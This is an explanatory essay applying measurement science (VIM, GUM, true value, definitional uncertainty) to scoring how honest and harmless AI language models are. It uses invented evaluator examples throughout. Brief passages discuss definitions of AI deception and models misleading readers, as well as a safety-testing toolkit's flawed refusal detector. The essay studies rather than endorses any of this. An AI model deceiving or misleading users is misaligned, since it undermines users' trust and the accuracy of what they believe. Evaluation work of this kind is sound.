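# Reporting measurement uncertainty for properties without a unique true value, such as honesty and harmlessness

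## What metrology means by true value, error and uncertainty

Developers and outside evaluators try to measure honesty and harmlessness in AI language models, the systems behind chatbots. They usually report the result as a single number, such as the share of a model's answers that were honest. Metrology, the science of measurement and its application, has precise terms for what such a number refers to and for the doubt about it. Most of these terms come from two works maintained by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which eight international organizations run together. The *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (VIM) is a dictionary whose third edition the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) issued in 2012. The *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (GUM), from 1993, gives the rules for calculating uncertainty.

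Suppose two evaluators, Ruth and Omar, each measure how honest a model is. Both read the same 1,000 answers, drawn at random from the model's ordinary use. Ruth counts an answer as dishonest if it asserts something the model says is false when asked directly. She finds 60 such answers and reports that the model is 94% honest. Omar counts those 60 plus another 110 in which every sentence is true but the choice of facts leads the reader to a false belief. He reports 83%. The figures are invented, but the situation is ordinary. Neither evaluator has misread an answer or miscounted. If they read 10,000 answers, each would estimate their own percentage more precisely, but their results would still differ by about eleven points.

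Loose definitions are common in this field. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks, the standard tests for language models, in a study cited in *The Benchmark Trap* (2026). More than half of the benchmarks had a contested definition of the concept under test or none. For slightly less than half, the makers gave no argument or evidence that the test measures its concept.

### From the measurand to the coverage interval

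The measurand is the quantity that someone intends to measure. The older edition of the VIM defined it as the particular quantity "subject to measurement". Ehrlich's *Overview and Rationale of the 3rd Edition of the International Vocabulary* compares the two wordings. The newer one allows for a common mistake, in which an evaluator intends to measure one quantity but collects data on another. A measurand must be specified by a description rather than a value. "The honesty of this model" is a very vague description. Ruth's measurand is much better described, as "the share of answers in ordinary use that assert nothing the model itself rejects as false". Omar uses the same name for a different measurand.

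Ruth's 94% is a measured value, the single number that represents her result. Its error is the difference between that number and a reference value. Piano (2026), in *An Introduction to Measurement Uncertainty*, takes the true value as the reference and writes the error as

ε = x(measured) − x(true).

Suppose that 93.2% of all the answers the model ever gives in ordinary use are honest by Ruth's definition. Her error is then +0.8 percentage points. She cannot know this without having every answer, correctly labeled. Part of an error can be random, such as the effect of which 1,000 answers she happened to draw, and that part tends to shrink as the sample grows. An error can also have a systematic part, for example if her raters regularly mistake jokes for lies, which makes her score too low however many answers they read.

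Uncertainty is different from error, though everyday speech confuses the two. The VIM defines it as a non-negative parameter that describes the dispersion of the values people attribute to a measurand, based on the information they have. JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023), the newest introduction to the GUM, defines it more plainly as the doubt about the true value that remains after the measurement. The committee's working groups could not agree to put a close variant of that wording into the next VIM, according to JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026). An evaluator can work out the uncertainty of a result, whereas its error can be positive or negative and is of unknown size. A result may happen to lie almost exactly on the true value and still have a large uncertainty, because the person reporting it cannot know how close it is.

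A standard uncertainty is an uncertainty in the form of a standard deviation. For a rate p from n independently drawn answers, the part that comes from sampling is

u = √(p(1 − p)/n).

With n = 1,000, this gives a standard uncertainty u of 0.75 percentage points for Ruth (p = 0.94) and 1.2 for Omar (p = 0.83). Multiplying u by a coverage factor k gives the expanded uncertainty, U = k·u. Most engineers use k = 2, which gives a probability of about 95% if the distribution is roughly normal, as Piano notes. The range from U below the measured value to U above it is a coverage interval, which contains the value of the measurand with a stated probability. Ruth's runs from 92.5% to 95.5% and Omar's from 80.6% to 85.4%.

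Sampling is seldom the only source of uncertainty. Suppose a recheck of some of Ruth's labels suggests that her raters' mistakes contribute a standard uncertainty of 1 point to the rate. Independent contributions combine as the root of the sum of their squares, so her total standard uncertainty becomes √(0.75² + 1²) = 1.25 points, and her interval widens to 91.5%–96.5%. The GUM combines components in the same way whether they are evaluated from the statistics of repeated observations (Type A) or from other information, such as expert judgement (Type B).

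Even the wider interval is far from overlapping Omar's. A reader who took both reports as measurements of "the honesty of the model" would conclude that someone had made a mistake.

### Definitional uncertainty and the sheet of metal

In the GUM's annex on true value, the example measurand is the thickness of a given sheet of material at a specified temperature. A technician brings the sheet close to that temperature and measures its thickness at one place with a micrometer (a hand-held screw gauge). The quantity measured, called the realized quantity, is the thickness at that place, at the actual temperature and under the pressure of the gauge. The technician then corrects the reading for the calibration of the gauge, the small departure from the specified temperature and the slight squeezing of the sheet. The corrected figure is the best estimate of a value that satisfies the definition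 of the measurand. If the technician had measured at a different place, the realized quantity and its true value would have been different, but that value would satisfy the definition equally well because the definition doesn't specify a place.

In an invented example, the technician takes ten readings at each of five places and, after the corrections, gets averages of 1,002, 1,004, 1,007, 1,012 and 1,015 µm (thousandths of a millimetre). Readings at any single place scatter with a standard deviation of 2 µm, so an average of ten has a standard uncertainty of 2/√10, or about 0.6 µm. With a thousand readings per place, it would fall to 0.06 µm. The five averages have a mean of 1,008 µm and a standard deviation of 5.4 µm, which the extra readings would not reduce. Someone who asks for "the thickness of the sheet" may be told 1,002 or 1,015 µm, and either answer is right to within about a micrometre.

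Those 5.4 µm are definitional uncertainty, which JCGM defines as the component "resulting from the finite amount of detail in the definition of a measurand". The GUM uses an older term, "intrinsic uncertainty". It is the practical minimum uncertainty for any measurement of that measurand, so a finer gauge does not lower it. Measuring the sheet in more places gives a better estimate of this uncertainty but does not reduce it, because the sheet is still just as uneven.

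Only a change in the definition moves the floor. If the customer asks for the thickness at the centre, the value is 1,015 µm, and the definition leaves far less open: how exactly to find the centre, the humidity, the air pressure and how the sheet is supported. If the customer asks for the average over the whole sheet, the value is near 1,008 µm. Provided the technician picked the five places at random, the standard uncertainty of this average is 5.4/√5, or about 2.4 µm, and measuring more places would reduce it. The floor for the original measurand stays the same, because the average is a different measurand. The average also doesn't help a customer who fears that the sheet will tear at its thinnest place.

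According to a note to the VIM's entry, a change in the descriptive detail leads to "another" definitional uncertainty. The new uncertainty may not be smaller. Had the customer asked for the thickness "at a representative place", the extra words would have caused a new dispute over what is representative. An evaluator who adds "with intent to mislead" to a definition of dishonesty runs the same risk, because someone must then decide what would show intent in a language model.

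Every place on the sheet is measured by the same rule for thickness, whereas the evaluators in the case of Ruth and Omar apply different rules. The diameter of a drilled hole is a closer parallel. A micrometer gives the distance between two opposite points, a coordinate measuring machine gives the diameter of the circle that best fits many points, and a plug gauge gives the diameter of the largest cylinder that will go in. If the hole is not perfectly round, these three diameters differ, and better instruments will not make them agree. *Titanic overconfidence* (2026) explains that in semiconductor manufacturing, the "linewidth" of a tiny printed line can likewise mean its width at the top, its width at the bottom or some kind of average, so a definition that does not specify which one allows a range of correct values. When national metrology institutes compare their results, they therefore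 try to agree on the definition of the measurand and to correct for any difference between it and what each institute actually measured.

How much detail the definition of a measurand needs depends on the accuracy required. The GUM gives the example of a steel bar about one metre long. If its length is needed to the nearest micrometre, the definition has to specify a temperature and a pressure, because steel expands by roughly 12 µm per metre for each degree of warming. If the length is needed only to the nearest millimetre, the definition can omit both.

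### One true value, a set of true values, or none

JCGM's annotated online VIM defines a *true quantity value* as a value "consistent with the definition of a quantity". This definition does not require that there be only one such value. The first note to the entry lists three positions on the matter, and the third edition of the VIM does not endorse any of them.

In the Error Approach, the measurand has a single true value, which nobody can know in practice, and the goal of measurement is to get as close to it as possible. The result differs from the true value because of random and systematic error. These need different treatment, and OIML adds that no rule exists for combining them into a total error, so people who use this approach usually estimate only an upper limit on the total. On this view, at least one of the two honesty scores is off by several points, and the evaluators' task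 is to find out which.

In the Uncertainty Approach, a set of true values is consistent with the definition of a measurand, because no definition has unlimited detail. A measurement can at best support an interval of reasonable values, which further information may narrow, but never to a point. If "honesty" is the measurand and both evaluators have interpreted the word acceptably, 94% and 83% can both be good estimates of true values. JCGM calls the set of true values unknowable in principle as well as in practice, because the model behind the measurement may be wrong or someone may have made a mistake without noticing.

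It is also possible to do without true values and instead assess metrological compatibility, which means checking whether results for the same measurand differ by less than a chosen multiple of the standard uncertainty of their difference. The International Electrotechnical Commission tends toward this approach. In its documents, the validity of a result depends on the calibration of the instrument, and the aim of measurement can be stated without mentioning a true value. Ruth and Omar's scores differ by 11 points. Since they read the same answers, the standard uncertainty of that difference is √(0.11 × 0.89/1,000), or about 1 point. With a multiple of 2, the limit is about 2 points, so their results are incompatible. They can't tell from this check whether the cause is a mistake or two different measurands with the same name.

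Two further notes to the entry cover cases where the disagreement hardly matters. A fundamental constant, such as the mass of the electron, is considered to have a single true value. And when definitional uncertainty is negligible compared with the other components of uncertainty, one may treat the measurand as having an "essentially unique" true value. The GUM takes this approach, so it regards the word "true" in "true value" as redundant. Ehrlich, who chairs the committee responsible for the VIM, makes the same assumption in his plain-language explanation, which describes uncertainty as a measure of how well people believe they know the essentially unique true value.

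The condition is easy to check against the honesty scores. Ruth's definition leaves some details open, such as what counts as an assertion. If these could move her rate by only 0.1 points, against a standard uncertainty of 1.25, she can treat her measurand as having one value and use the GUM's formulas unchanged. Someone who reports "honesty" without choosing between the two definitions can't do this, because the choice moves the score by 11 points, roughly nine times the standard uncertainty of Ruth's result.

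### Quantities and labels

The VIM distinguishes quantities from nominal properties. A quantity, such as the rate of honest answers, has a magnitude that can be expressed as a number and a reference, such as a unit. A nominal property has no magnitude. The VIM's examples include the colour of a paint sample, a two-letter country code and the sequence of amino acids in a protein chain. The label "harmful" on a single answer is also the value of a nominal property, so the difference between it and another label has no magnitude.

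Measurement, as the *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* defines it, does not apply to nominal properties. ISO/IEC's draft fourth edition of the VIM, which went out for a vote in April 2026, has a new chapter on the "examination" of nominal properties, with an entry for examination uncertainty. A rater who decides whether an answer is harmful performs an examination. An evaluator who then divides the number of harmful answers by the number of all answers obtains a quantity, because the VIM counts numbers of entities, and certain ratios of like quantities, as quantities of dimension one.

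Ordinal quantities lie between the two, with an order but no meaningful differences or ratios. The VIM's example is abdominal pain on a scale from zero to five. A harm rating from zero to five is also ordinal. An answer rated 4 is worse than one rated 2, but we can't conclude that it is twice as bad. Averaging such ratings assumes that the steps between them are equal, which nobody has established.

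True values, standard uncertainties and coverage intervals therefore apply to the rate. Doubt about a label affects the rate by changing how many answers could be counted as harmful. Suppose that of 1,000 answers, 40 are harmful on any reasonable reading of "harmful", 900 are harmless on any reasonable reading, and 60 depend on the reading. The rate of harmful answers is then between 4% and 10%, but none of the 60 labels has an uncertainty interval of its own. If seven in ten raters call one of those answers harmful, the 70% is a valid quantity that describes the raters, but it doesn't mean the answer is 70% harmful.

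## Choosing between one true value, a set of true values and none

Before collecting labels, an evaluator has to decide whether the score will represent the property's one true value, one of a set of true values, or only the result of a particular procedure. The VIM allows all three, so the choice depends on the property, and above all on why it lacks a single true value.

### What each position requires of a property

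A property has one true value if its definition and the facts together fix a single number, give or take an amount too small to matter. In *Modeling measurement*, Mari and Giordani describe a realist standpoint on which a quantity has a definite value whether or not anyone measures it, and measurement discovers that value. Temperature turned out to be such a property. Mercury and alcohol thermometers marked to agree at two fixed points give readings that differ by several degrees in between. In the nineteenth century, physicists defined temperature in a way that doesn't depend on any particular liquid, which let them determine each thermometer's error.

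The same might happen with honesty, at least in part. If researchers could reliably read from a model's internal activity which statements it treats as true, that would give Ruth's definition a firmer basis, because she counts the answers that assert something the model rejects. It wouldn't show that Omar is wrong to ask whether readers come away with a false belief. The prospects are worse for harmlessness, because harm happens to people outside the model and depends on what they do with an answer.

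An evaluator can also give any property a single true value by defining it in enough detail, as Ruth did for her measurand. That value applies only to the property as she defined it, so reporting "94% honest" in a headline without the definition overstates what she measured.

A property has a set of true values only if it meets four conditions, so disagreement about its definition is not enough. The definitions must be versions of one property, somebody must be able to say roughly which versions belong, each version must give an essentially unique value, and the purpose of the measurement must leave the choice between versions open. The last condition fails when a regulator wants to know how often a chatbot leaves patients with a false belief. That purpose rules out Ruth's definition, so the regulator should have a single score by Omar's rule rather than a set.

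Of the three options, doing without true values requires the least, because it needs only a procedure that other people can repeat. The Rockwell hardness of steel is the number that results when a machine presses a specified tip into the metal under specified loads and records the depth. There is no "real" Rockwell hardness apart from the test. This comes close to what Mari and Giordani call the instrumentalist standpoint, on which measurement assigns a value rather than discovering one. Many benchmark scores make most sense when read this way. If a model scores 87 on a fixed list of questions, with a fixed judge model (a language model that labels the answers in place of human raters), that score is a fact and can be compared with the scores of other models that took the same test. But it does not show that the model is honest 87% of the time, which is what most readers of a benchmark table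 want to know.

### Four reasons for the lack of a single value

People who say that honesty or harmlessness "has no true value" may mean different things, and using a set of true values doesn't suit every meaning.

Sometimes the definition leaves out a condition. Suppose a model gives harmful answers 3% of the time with the developer's standard instructions, 7% without them and 5% when users write in Swahili. Everyone applies the same rule for "harmful", but the definition doesn't specify the conditions under which to apply it. As with the sheet of metal, a set of true values represents this property well. Evaluators need the set least in this case, though, because they can state the condition, or specify the mix of conditions in ordinary use and report the average. Leaving the condition open makes sense mainly when readers will use the model in circumstances that nobody can foresee.

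Vagueness is harder to remove. An answer that explains the general principle of picking a lock is harmless, and a step-by-step guide to opening a particular model of front-door lock probably isn't. Between them are answers with progressively more detail, and "harmful" doesn't obviously start to apply at any point. More facts about the answers would not settle where to draw the line. If the possible lines differ only in strictness, every answer that counts as harmful under a laxer line also counts under a stricter one, along with some others, so the rate changes in small steps as the line moves. For the model with 40 clearly harmful answers out of 1,000 and 60 that depend on the reading, the rate can be any of 61 values from 4.0% to 10.0%, in steps of 0.1 percentage points, if the 60 can be put in order of severity. A range represents this fairly because each of these values corresponds to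 an acceptable line.

Ambiguity can look like vagueness. The philosopher W. V. Quine gave a way to tell them apart in *Word and Object* (1960), where he noted that an ambiguous word can be clearly true and clearly false of the same thing. A dark feather, for example, is light in weight but not in color. A vague word instead has borderline cases, such as an answer about locks that is neither clearly harmful nor clearly harmless. By this test, "honest" is ambiguous between "sincere" and "accurate". If a model repeats a popular myth and also affirms it when asked directly, its answer is clearly honest in the first sense and clearly not honest in the second.

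Suppose a model scores 97% for sincerity and 70% for accuracy. Reporting its honesty as "70–97%" suggests a single property that lies somewhere in that range, but there may be no reasonable way to define either concept more precisely that gives 80%. The scores can also change independently over time, since training that teaches the model more facts may raise its accuracy without changing its sincerity. The evaluator should therefore report sincerity and accuracy as two measurands that share the name "honesty", rather than as a set of true values for one.

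Ruth and Omar are a less clear case. Every answer that is dishonest for Ruth is also dishonest for Omar, as though they applied different thresholds to the same property. But if someone asked them what they meant, Ruth might immediately say "lying" and Omar "deceiving". Speakers can usually say which sense of an ambiguous word they meant, whereas someone who calls an answer about locks harmful has no exact threshold to report. Reflection alone probably won't settle whether these two definitions belong to one property, but data on how the two scores vary across many models would help.

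Raters can also disagree about values. Two raters might read an answer that gives an adult frank advice on taking a recreational drug at lower risk. They agree on how many overdoses the advice would prevent and how many people would try the drug because of it. They also agree that "harmful" means leaving people worse off in a way that matters morally. Yet one calls the answer harmful because it makes drug use seem normal, while the other thinks the real harm would be to withhold it. In 1956, the philosopher W. B. Gallie called such concepts "essentially contested", meaning that people who use them keep arguing about their proper use, and that the argument is part of what the concepts are for. Adding detail to the definition doesn't end the dispute, because the raters will disagree about which detail to add.

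An evaluator can record that the rate is 5% on one rater's view and 9% on the other's, but calling both values true needs a separate argument. Neither rater thinks the other's figure is true, so an evaluator who says both are has taken a third position, a form of moral relativism. If there is a correct moral answer that nobody can yet prove, the Error Approach fits and at least one of the rates is wrong. If there is no correct answer, there may be no true rate either.

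A report can drop the word "true" and make each rate conditional. Two raters who disagree about what counts as harmful can both accept the claim "If we don't count risks that informed adults choose for themselves, 5% of the answers are harmful." Someone still has to decide which views to include, and that decision can't be made statistically. Including a view that almost nobody holds could greatly widen the range, while leaving out a minority's view would make the model look less controversial than it is.

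Most real disagreements have several causes, so it helps to separate them. Suppose one team reports that 4% of a model's answers are harmful and another reports 13%. The second team ran the model without the developer's instructions, and its rate falls to 9% with them. Of the remaining five percentage points, two come from rude answers, which the first team scores separately under politeness. Another two come from advice about drugs, on which the teams have different moral views. The last comes from borderline cases, such as answers about locks. Only this last point of the original nine reflects the kind of vagueness that a set of true values represents without further comment.

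### When the spread is larger than everything else

The standard examples in metrology involve differences of micrometres. A metrologist could therefore object that the VIM allows for a set of true values only to acknowledge the small differences that remain however carefully a quantity is defined. Given an eleven-point gap between two honesty scores, the metrologist would tell the evaluators to write a better definition.

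The VIM's wording gives the objection little support. JCGM sets no limit on how far apart the true values may lie, and it treats negligible definitional uncertainty as a special case, which implies that the uncertainty can also be significant. But metrologists' practice does support the objection. They decide how detailed a definition should be by how much accuracy someone needs, as with the steel bar, so to them a large spread of true values means that the definition is not detailed enough for that purpose.

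A large spread between definitions should be reported separately from the uncertainty within each one. If someone instead treated the gap between Ruth's and Omar's scores as one more component of uncertainty, and assumed that every value from 83% to 94% was equally likely, the gap would contribute a standard uncertainty of 11/√12, or about 3.2 points. Combined with Ruth's 1.25 points from sampling and rater mistakes, that makes 3.4, and the reported result would be "88.5% ± 6.8 points". The calculation follows the usual rules, but 88.5% isn't the honesty rate under either definition, so it's hard to say what the equal probabilities are probabilities of. With a spread of 0.1 points, this wouldn't matter, because the midpoint would be within 0.05 points of every true value.

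Whether a set of true values is legitimate depends more on the reason for the spread than on its size. A badly rolled sheet of metal may vary in thickness by a whole millimetre, but the set is still legitimate because the sheet has a thickness at every place. Sincerity and accuracy would still be two properties even if a model happened to score 94% for both.

The size of the range determines whether the result is useful. If a customer's target uncertainty (the largest uncertainty acceptable for the decision) is three points, a range of eleven points is too wide, and somebody has to choose a definition. The metrologist's advice is right in that situation, but it works less well where people disagree about values, because a more detailed definition would then settle the number by excluding one side's view.

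### The dispute over "the" value

Metrologists disagree about whether a measurand must have a single value. The GUM defined uncertainty in 1993 as a parameter describing the dispersion of the values attributed to a measurand, and the VIM adopted this definition almost unchanged. The definition does not mention true values, so an evaluator can use it for a property with one true value, several or none.

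In 2015, Antonio Possolo, a statistician at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), proposed defining uncertainty as doubt about the true value, and JCGM adopted this definition in its 2023 introduction to the GUM. At a webinar on 2 July 2025, JCGM presented a version for the next edition of the VIM that omitted the word "true": "doubt about the value of the measurand that remains after making a measurement". A note in JCGM's background paper for the webinar described "true" as redundant. The new version still refers to a single value, because "the value" is singular.

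Walter Bich, who convenes the working group responsible for the GUM, made the case for the change in *Measurement uncertainty* (2025). He argued that the current definition is so close to that of standard uncertainty that people confuse the concept with one way of expressing it. A "non-negative parameter" is also too narrow for much of modern metrology, where a result may consist of several related quantities or come from a Bayesian calculation. "Doubt" covers all of these and extends easily to classification, including classification by AI. Laboratories would still report standard uncertainties and coverage intervals as they do now.

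*Measurement uncertainty redefined* (Possolo, 2025) traces the motivation for a new definition to Thompson's 2011 critique of the current one. It also discusses the worry that a word like "doubt" could make laboratory results sound unreliable, especially in medicine. Possolo sees a smaller difference between the Error Approach and the Uncertainty Approach than the VIM suggests. In a 2021 referee report, *Truth and Uncertainty at the Crossroads*, he endorsed the conclusion that error and uncertainty are complementary interpretations of the same doubt about the true value.

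Six members of the working group responsible for the VIM, writing in their own names, replied in *What is measurement uncertainty?* (Mari, Brown and colleagues, 2025). They object that the new definition turns a mathematical entity into a psychological one, and ask whether metrologists would want to write uncertainty budgets as lists of doubts. They also object that the definition changes the subject. The GUM concerns the validity of a measured value, which people produce and therefore know, while the new definition concerns a truth they generally don't know.

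Their remaining objection, the important one for honesty and harmlessness, is that "the value of the measurand" implies exactly one value. The definition would then apply only to measurands with no definitional uncertainty, and most everyday measurands have some. Mari and colleagues suspect that the singular comes from estimation theory, the branch of statistics that infers unknown parameters from data, usually on the assumption that each parameter has one true value. They think metrologists should instead fit their mathematics to the things they measure. They would rather broaden the old definition, for example by replacing "parameter" with "mathematical entity". They want a definition that works without any reference to true values. They don't argue for sets of true values, and they take no position on whether true values exist or are unique.

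Bich had anticipated the problem. On one slide he insists on "the, not a true value", citing estimation theory, and adds that uniqueness is controversial. He addresses the problem with a clause in the GUM about phenomena that can only be described by a distribution of values, or that depend on something else, such as time. These phenomena have several measurands, which are all the quantities needed to describe the distribution or the dependence. An evaluator could treat honesty in the same way, as a rate that depends on the definition, with 94% under Ruth's and 83% under Omar's. Each rate is then a separate measurand with a single value.

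Both sides would allow the evaluator to publish the same list of definitions and rates. They disagree about whether those rates are the values of a property called "the honesty of the model". Bich's solution seems better for ambiguity, where there are several measurands. It is more awkward for vagueness, because nobody who asks how often a model is harmful has 61 separate quantities in mind. Mari and colleagues' broader definition describes that situation more naturally.

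The outcome so far favours the old wording. Soon after the webinar, its host, the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), announced in *Webinar explores future definition of 'measurement uncertainty'* (2025) that the new definition would appear in the next draft of the VIM. JCGM reported in January 2026 that, of about 450 audience members who answered a poll, two-thirds supported the change, but half said they needed more justification to form an opinion. The background paper had described the new wording as the consensus of the two working groups, but they could not agree. The group responsible for the VIM went back to the definition in the third edition.

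The draft fourth edition defines concepts such as error and accuracy using reference values, which include true values. ISO/IEC's introduction to the draft explains that this leaves room for different views on the use of "true value". The draft also treats a statement such as "the mass of this object is 0.1234 kg" as an equation between two masses, and the working group revised the entry for "true value" to match. The draft keeps a separate entry for definitional uncertainty.

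Voting on the draft was due to end on 14 July 2026, and ISO lists the document as under development, at the stage "close of voting". BIPM's *JCGM-WG2:VIM* (2026) lists a VIM working group meeting for 7 to 11 December 2026, and JCGM's next annual meeting is on 22 January 2027. If the member organizations accept the draft, only editorial changes can be made to it, and JCGM will keep technical comments for a later edition. An evaluator can therefore expect the definition based on dispersion to stay in force for some years.

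### Coverage intervals when there are several true values

Raghu Kacker, who also works at NIST, has drawn a more radical conclusion than Mari and colleagues. *True value and uncertainty in measurement* (Kacker, 2018) shares the Uncertainty Approach's premise that descriptions are always incomplete, so most measurands have a range of true values. The GUM's original concept of uncertainty allows for this range because it concerns only the values that people assign, but Kacker argues that a coverage interval with a stated probability does not, because it presupposes a unique true value. Kacker (2016) accused JCGM of restoring an idea from before the GUM and asked it either to remove the inconsistency or to stop calling the later documents supplements to the GUM.

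When a property has more than one true value, "the probability that the interval contains the true value" could mean several things. In the honesty scores, Ruth's interval, from 91.5% to 96.5%, has a probability of about 95% of containing the true rate under her definition. Suppose someone reads it as an interval for "honesty", which also has a true value near 83%. The probability that the interval contains at least one of the two values is still about 95%, the probability that it contains both is practically zero, and the probability that it contains one chosen by coin toss is a little under 50%.

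Kacker's conclusion is too strong for measurands like Ruth's, which have an "essentially unique" value. For such measurands, it makes almost no difference whether the interval must contain one of the true values or all of them.

Even when two values are far apart, an evaluator can calculate a probability for a claim about them, provided that the evaluator specifies which values the claim covers. Counting only the uncertainty from sampling, the lower end of Omar's interval is 80.6% and the upper end of Ruth's is 95.5%. Omar's true rate lies below 80.6% with a probability of about 2.5%, and Ruth's lies above 95.5% with the same probability. The interval from 80.6% to 95.5% therefore contains both rates with a probability of at least about 95%. This probability does not apply to the rate under a third definition that neither of them considered.

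### Whether several values can all be true

A set of true values also faces a logical objection, because it seems to allow several different truths about the same thing. If the model's honesty rate equals both 94% and 83%, then 94 equals 83. Mari (2012), in *On the relations between error and uncertainty in measurement*, remarks that allowing several truths might appear to violate the principle of non-contradiction. Mari and Giordani repeat the remark in a footnote and say that they will not discuss it further.

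Mari and Giordani's own theory suggests one reply. They hold that a statement is true of a model (a simplified description, not a language model), and that this description is more or less similar to the world. For example, people find the area of a sheet of paper by treating it as a perfect rectangle and multiplying its length by its width. The product is the true area of the rectangle, but the real sheet has slightly crooked edges, so there is some uncertainty about how well the result applies to it. Similarly, 94% could be true of honesty as Ruth describes it and 83% of honesty as Omar describes it. The two statements would then be about different things, so they wouldn't contradict each other. But there would no longer be a single property with a set of true values, which is the right result for ambiguous words but an unwelcome one for vague words.

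Supervaluationism is a philosophical reply to vagueness that keeps the single property. Its classic statement is Kit Fine's 1975 article *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*. Fine considers all the admissible ways of making a vague word completely precise. An admissible way must respect the clear cases, so a definition of "harmful" cannot exclude a clearly harmful answer. It must also respect the connections between words. If a blob of colour is on the border between pink and red, people may draw the line on either side of it, but they may not count the blob as both pink and red. A statement is true if it holds under every admissible way of making its words precise, and false if it fails under every one. Otherwise it is neither true nor false.

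In the example with 60 borderline answers, "between 4% and 10% of the answers are harmful" and "fewer than 12% are harmful" are both true, because they hold wherever we draw the line between harmful and harmless. "Exactly 7% are harmful" is neither true nor false. "The rate is 4% and the rate is 10%" is false because no single line gives both values, so using a set of true values doesn't lead to a contradiction.

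On Fine's theory, it is true that the model has exactly one rate of harmful answers, because every admissible line gives exactly one rate. But it isn't true of any particular number that it is the rate. Many philosophers find this hard to accept.

Fine's theory also fits the VIM's vocabulary imperfectly. The VIM calls a value true if it is consistent with the definition, which here means that it holds under at least one admissible line. Fine requires a statement to hold under all admissible lines to be true, so for him neither 4% nor 10% is the true rate. Subvaluationism, a rival theory that Dominic Hyde defended in 1997, is closer to the VIM. On this theory, "the rate is 4%" and "the rate is 10%" are both true, but it is a mistake to infer that they are true together.

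Fine's stricter usage is safer for a published evaluation, because a developer who learns that 4% is "a true value" of the harm rate has a strong incentive to quote that figure alone. Under the stricter usage, the evaluator states without qualification only what holds under every admissible definition, and reports any other figure with the definition that produced it.

Some philosophers reject this approach. Timothy Williamson argued in *Vagueness* (1994) that even vague words have sharp boundaries, which nobody can know. This is the Error Approach applied to language. One of the 61 rates would be correct, but we couldn't find out which. If Williamson is right, it makes sense to assign each line a probability of being the correct one, whereas on Fine's theory no single line is correct. An evaluator who reports a probability distribution over definitions should therefore say what the probabilities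 stand for. They might describe how many raters prefer each definition, which is useful to know but doesn't show where a correct line lies.

A more practical difficulty is that "admissible" is also vague. Some people would count an answer as harmful if it merely mentions how the pins in a lock work, and it's unclear whether that reading is reasonable. If accepting it adds five answers to the harmful ones, the top of the range rises from 10% to 10.5%. "At most 10% of the answers are harmful" is then false, but "fewer than 20% are harmful" is still true. Claims that hold only at the edge of a range depend on who drew up the list of definitions, so an evaluator shouldn't base a decision on them.

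Fine's rule is useful even when raters disagree about values, although its meaning changes. If one rater's moral view gives a harm rate of 5% and the other's gives 9%, both can accept that at least 5% of the answers are harmful, without either granting that the other's view is true or even admissible.

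## Writing down the admissible definitions of honesty and harmlessness

An admissible definition is a fully specified version of a property that suits the stated purpose and that informed people could accept. To list such definitions for "honesty", an evaluator can start with the decision that somebody will base on the score. This is quicker than starting with a collection of the word's meanings, because the decision usually rules out many of them.

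### From purpose to measurand

JCGM gives the same advice for physical quantities in GUM-6, its 2020 guide to measurement models. The choice of measurand depends on the purpose of the measurement and may take account of the target uncertainty. One of the guide's examples is a machined part that should be round but has slight lobes. For a piston, which has to fit inside a cylinder, the diameter is that of the smallest circle that encloses its outline, and for the cylinder, it is that of the largest circle that fits inside its outline.

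A piston with three lobes can be 20.00 mm wide in every direction without being round. Suppose the smallest circle around it has a diameter of 20.03 mm, and the largest circle inside it 19.97 mm. All three figures are reasonable answers to "how wide is it?", but you need the 20.03 mm figure to explain why the piston jams in a round hole of 20.01 mm.

The choice between definitions of honesty also depends on purpose. The regulator concerned about misled patients needed Omar's rule, whereas a researcher looking for models that knowingly lie needs one like Ruth's. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) discusses a well-known broad definition of AI deception, systematically inducing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. That definition is suitable for classifying risks but too coarse to explain why a model gave a misleading answer. A list of several definitions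 is necessary only when the purpose is broad, as when a ministry wants "an honest assistant for the general public".

As with the steel bar, the target uncertainty determines how detailed each definition must be. JCGM's test is that the value should be "unique for all practical purposes". If the ministry needs the rate to within two percentage points, the definition can leave open a detail that changes the rate by only 0.2 points, such as how to treat jokes, but it must specify whether misleading omissions count.

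The definition should also state the conditions of measurement. Buyers and sellers of natural gas agree on a reference temperature and pressure in their contracts. The length of a gauge block, a metal block used as a length standard, is defined as its length at 20 °C. A laboratory at 23 °C can still report that length by correcting for the metal's known expansion. Evaluators have no similar way to convert a harm rate measured with the developer's standard instructions into the rate without them, so they have to test the model under the conditions they want to report.

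### What an agreed procedure gains and loses

People can also settle a definition by convention, as they do for the Rockwell hardness of steel. For Rockwell C, ISO 6508 specifies a diamond cone and a force of 1,471 newtons. Because everyone uses the same tip and force, laboratories can compare results and a buyer can write the required hardness into a contract.

The drawback is that the number has no meaning beyond the procedure until someone shows that it predicts something else, such as how fast a gear wears down. The convention also doesn't fully specify the measurand. According to JCGM, it could be the hardness at a specified point or the average over several points, and "the hardness of the material" is an adequate description only if the material is substantially uniform and stable. A language model's behaviour varies far more from prompt to prompt than the hardness of good steel varies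 from place to place.

Anthropic describes a similar trade-off in training its Claude models. Specific rules make a model's actions more predictable, transparent and testable, but people can apply them badly in unforeseen situations.

A convention can also be repeatable but a poor measure. *SafeTuneBed* (2025), a toolkit for testing whether models stay safe after further training, defines attack success rate as the share of harmful questions that get no refusal. It detects refusals from a list of phrases, which includes "I'm sorry" but also "Hello!". An answer that begins "Hello! Here is how to make the poison" would therefore count as a refusal, while "That would hurt someone, so no" would count as a successful attack. Every laboratory that used the list would get the same score from the same answers, with the same errors.

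### Four definitions of honesty

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) say in *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* that the many definitions of honesty in language models cause confusion. Four of these definitions differ enough that they need to be listed separately.

The simplest is that the model's statements match the world. *Truthful AI* (2021) calls this truthfulness and writes it as

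for every statement S: states(S) ⇒ true(S).

Benchmarks such as TruthfulQA, which asks about popular misconceptions, come closest to this definition. Since nobody knows every truth, *Truthful AI* proposes a more practical standard: avoiding "negligent" falsehoods, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that the system could feasibly have recognized as such.

*Truthful AI* reserves the word "honest" for a system whose statements match its own beliefs:

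for every statement S: states(S) ⇒ believes(S).

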